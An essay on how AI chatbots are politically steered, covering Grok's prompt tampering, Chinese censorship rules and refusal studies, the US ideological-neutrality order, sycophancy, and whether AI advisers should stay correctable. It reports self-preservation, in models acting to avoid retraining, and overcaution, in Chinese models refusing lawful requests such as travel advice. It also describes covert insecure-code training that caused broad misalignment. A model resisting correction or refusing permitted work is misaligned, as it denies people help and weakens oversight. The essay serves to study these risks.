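Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide", the false claim that someone is trying to exterminate white South Africans, in replies to people who had asked about other things, such as a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The news site SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

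Other changes followed Musk's complaints. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and its answer changed to low fertility rates. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". According to Fortune (2025), new instructions in July told it to assume that some information from the media was biased and to give "politically incorrect" answers.

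The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports the responses to one question, which asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents.

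By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData (2025). Some of that movement may be random, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Even so, changing the prompt seems to let an owner quickly tilt the answers overall, but not control each one precisely.

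It can also go badly wrong. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Musk had announced an update that would "significantly" improve it. xAI, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a change to the software around the model was enough to cause this behavior without any retraining.

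### China's rules

Unlike Musk, who controls one company's chatbot, the Chinese government sets rules for a whole industry. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering many of these services to the public, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the compulsory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

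The regulator also checks the models' answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using data sources that officials considered questionable. Other companies improved the filters that block politically sensitive content.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the five others. Some replies were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of the answers from DeepSeek, the most recent Chinese model in the test, were completely inaccurate, versus 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

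The study can't prove that the rules caused this, because Chinese models also learn from different text. However, the gap between Chinese and other models remained when the researchers asked in English, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least often. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower rate.

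To separate political restrictions from general caution, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the city was Beijing or Shanghai than when it was Washington, Atlanta or an invented town. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. Research has found that Chinese internet censorship also targets mobilisation more than criticism, because a crowd can threaten a regime in a way that a complaint can't.

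A broader comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But chance could explain this, and the gap disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The evidence is therefore stronger for restrictions on particular subjects than for a general difference between the two countries' models.

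This probably happens outside China too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions asked in Russian about political figures, though a model sometimes refuses simply because it lacks information about the person.

A government's restrictions may affect even models it doesn't regulate. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran a test from Australia in which it gave ten commercial models identical political requests about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as though the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that applications built on such models could spread these restrictions without anyone intending it.

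### The American order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and not favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A vendor that breaks its contract can lose it and have to pay for removing the model.

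Taken literally, these are good requirements for an honest adviser. But the government decides what counts as ideology. The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer worried about its contract might therefore avoid these subjects even when it had good evidence to present.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, restates the rule without that example. It lets agencies ask vendors what they have changed to comply with another government's regulations. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

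By October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys much of what the government uses, had removed most of the references to "unbiased AI principles" from its standard contract clause but kept a right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that officials could label any content ideological and refuse to work with the model's developer. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave its buyers template language for enforcing the principles the same month and told them that compliance was mandatory. These documents set conditions for contracts, so they don't show whether any model's answers have changed.

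| | Grok | China's rules | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's owner and staff | The national government | The federal government, as a customer |
| Stated aim | Political neutrality and seeking the truth | Core socialist values, national unity and social stability | Accuracy and ideological neutrality |
| Reach | One company's chatbot | AI services offered to the public | Models that federal agencies buy |
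| Main means of control | Direct changes to the prompt | Approval before release, audits, fines and closure | Disclosure and loss of contracts |

Musk and the American government both say they aim for truth, so a stated aim is weak evidence of how honest the resulting adviser will be. Who can object matters more. Grok's users can switch to another chatbot, and an American developer can give up federal contracts and keep its other customers. A committed ruler could have both Musk's direct access to the prompt and the Chinese government's reach, with nobody able to refuse.

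### Drifting towards the user without an order

Models can also move towards their owner's views without being told to. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own but, because xAI had made it, tried to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis.

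Sycophancy can develop in the same unplanned way. Suppose a ruler gives a higher rating to a report that the camps are working but need better guards than to one that says they are failing. After hundreds of rounds of post-training on such ratings, the adviser might never mention failure, even though the ruler sincerely asked for the truth every time.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used model GPT-4o because it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The company said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions in ways it had not intended. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could reverse the update within days because it had an earlier version and because users and staff could see that something was wrong, but a ruler who enjoyed the flattery would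 have no reason to complain.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, cite earlier research in which sycophantic replies made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility. Their own findings were more complicated. They asked 616 British adults to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead. The researchers instructed the model to maintain one of the two positions or assigned it none, and never told it to persuade.

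People moved towards whichever position the model maintained, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. Even when the model had no assigned position, it moved them in a pro-feminist direction. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation, but was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't change opinions. The researchers classed each conversation as either sycophantic or not, and almost all were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. But the experiment shows that a model can flatter someone while arguing against them. An adviser with a soothing manner could still tell a ruler unwelcome things, and the ruler might find them easier to hear. An adviser that also changes its conclusions to please the ruler is a more serious problem, because the ruler would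 feel well advised but learn nothing.

### Keeping a dogma to one subject

Rulers still need accurate information about practical matters, such as whether the harvest has failed. Many would therefore want an adviser that defends the doctrine and is reliable about everything else.

Judging by Chinese models, this seems partly possible. Pan and Xu note that DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models when it came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek refused over a third of the questions about Chinese politics in their test. The results with place names also show that a restriction can be quite specific.

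But restrictions also affect requests they were not meant to block. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some requests that only criticised the government, even though the models could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify them. A company that risks punishment for allowing too much, but not for blocking too much, has good reason to filter broadly.

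It is also easier to keep a refusal to discuss a subject from affecting a model's other answers than a falsehood about it. Suppose the doctrine is that a secret network blew up a railway bridge, when in fact the metal had cracked. A model trained not to discuss the bridge can still give engineers accurate information about metal. A model trained to say that this kind of steel never cracks may give them dangerous advice about the next bridge. The ruler could have it deny the cracks in this bridge only, but its answers would then contradict each other, and an engineer might notice. A doctrine with many factual claims will cause many such problems.

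Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Teaching a model a doctrine might therefore affect its other behavior less if the training presents the doctrine as patriotic duty rather than deception, though this experiment did not test political beliefs.

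A ruler could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping two advisers. xAI already sells businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, and in the Times test it gave much more neutral political answers than the public version. A ruler could likewise give generals and engineers an accurate model and the public a doctrinal one. The ruler could also ask the accurate model about the doctrine, but would have to choose to do so.

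### What might keep an adviser honest

Rulers need accurate information, which gives them some reason not to retrain an adviser. Liu and colleagues summarise research showing that authoritarian governments have an incentive to allow criticism that exposes corrupt or failing officials, while blocking messages that help people organise. A ruler with the same priorities might welcome an AI's report that a governor is stealing grain. This incentive gives rulers much less reason to tolerate advice that questions their own aims.

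Published rules could help outsiders see when someone has changed an adviser. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each describing how the company wants its models to behave. Comparing a model's answers with such a document helps only if the document matches what the company uses. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, but in July it partly blamed the antisemitic posts on an instruction that Willison found was missing from the published prompt history.

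Outside audits don't rely on the owner's word. The Times tested Grok directly, and Liu and colleagues revealed a political restriction by changing a few words in each request. The American guidance mentions a similar method, in which vendors compare a model's answers to pairs of political questions. All of these tests need access to the model, which a ruler can refuse. Even if an audit goes ahead, someone else has to be able to act on its findings. Velez and colleagues note that a company whose chatbot pushes an agenda too openly risks losing users, but the only user of a ruler's private adviser is the ruler, who asked for the change.

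A stronger safeguard would be to divide control, so that nobody could change the adviser without the consent of several institutions, such as its developer, a court and a foreign partner. If all *n* of them must agree, and each independently approves a harmful change with probability *h* and a good one with probability *g*, then

P(harmful change passes) = *h*ⁿ

P(good change passes) = *g*ⁿ

Suppose pressure from the ruler raises *h* to 0.7, and *g* is 0.9. With three institutions, a harmful change passes 34% of the time and a good one 73%. With ten, the figures are 3% and 35%. Ten institutions therefore block almost all harmful changes, but also most good ones.

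These invented figures are also optimistic because they assume the judges decide independently, and a ruler who can threaten one judge can probably threaten the rest. Dividing control over one model would not stop the ruler from using another. Some capable models have openly available weights, which anyone with enough computing power and expertise can download and retrain. The safeguard would work only if the protected adviser were much better than any alternative, or if the ruler had no lawful way to replace it.

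### An adviser nobody can alter

Developers could try to build an adviser that nobody can alter. If it were honest and humane, a ruler could not turn it into a propagandist. It could also keep raising the same objections for decades, through changes of government and after every human critic had died or fallen silent.

The adviser's makers might get its values wrong. They might teach it to care too little about some group of people, or to follow a rule that works well today but terribly in a situation they never imagined. Nobody has a reliable way to check a model's values completely, and a serious fault may not show for years. If people can't correct the adviser, its mistake could last as long as the ruler's ideology would have, and the adviser would be trying to persuade people of it the whole time.

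Even ordinary errors need correction. Willison (2026) quotes a system prompt used to tell Claude Opus 5 about recent events involving export controls, because they had happened after its training and it might otherwise have denied them. xAI used the same method to change Grok's politics. A model can't easily tell which instructions are corrections, since a ruler could also present a false report of a massacre's causes as news the model had missed. The model could ask for evidence, but a ruler who controls the newspapers and archives can supply it.

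In experiments, some models have acted in ways that would help them avoid retraining, but a model could protect bad values this way as easily as good ones.

The case for keeping models correctable is strongest while the people in charge of them answer to courts, voters and competitors, who can object to a bad correction. Under a ruler who answers to nobody, the case is at its weakest, because the person the adviser most needs to criticise is the one who can correct it. Developers have to decide whether to keep a model correctable before they know who will eventually control it.

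One compromise would let people change the adviser only through a slow procedure with a public record, so that a ruler could not rewrite it quickly or in secret. Urgent faults would then take longer to fix, and a patient ruler could still wait out the procedure. The institutions that run it would also need to be in place before anyone gained unchecked power, since a ruler who already controlled the courts and the computers could force through any change.
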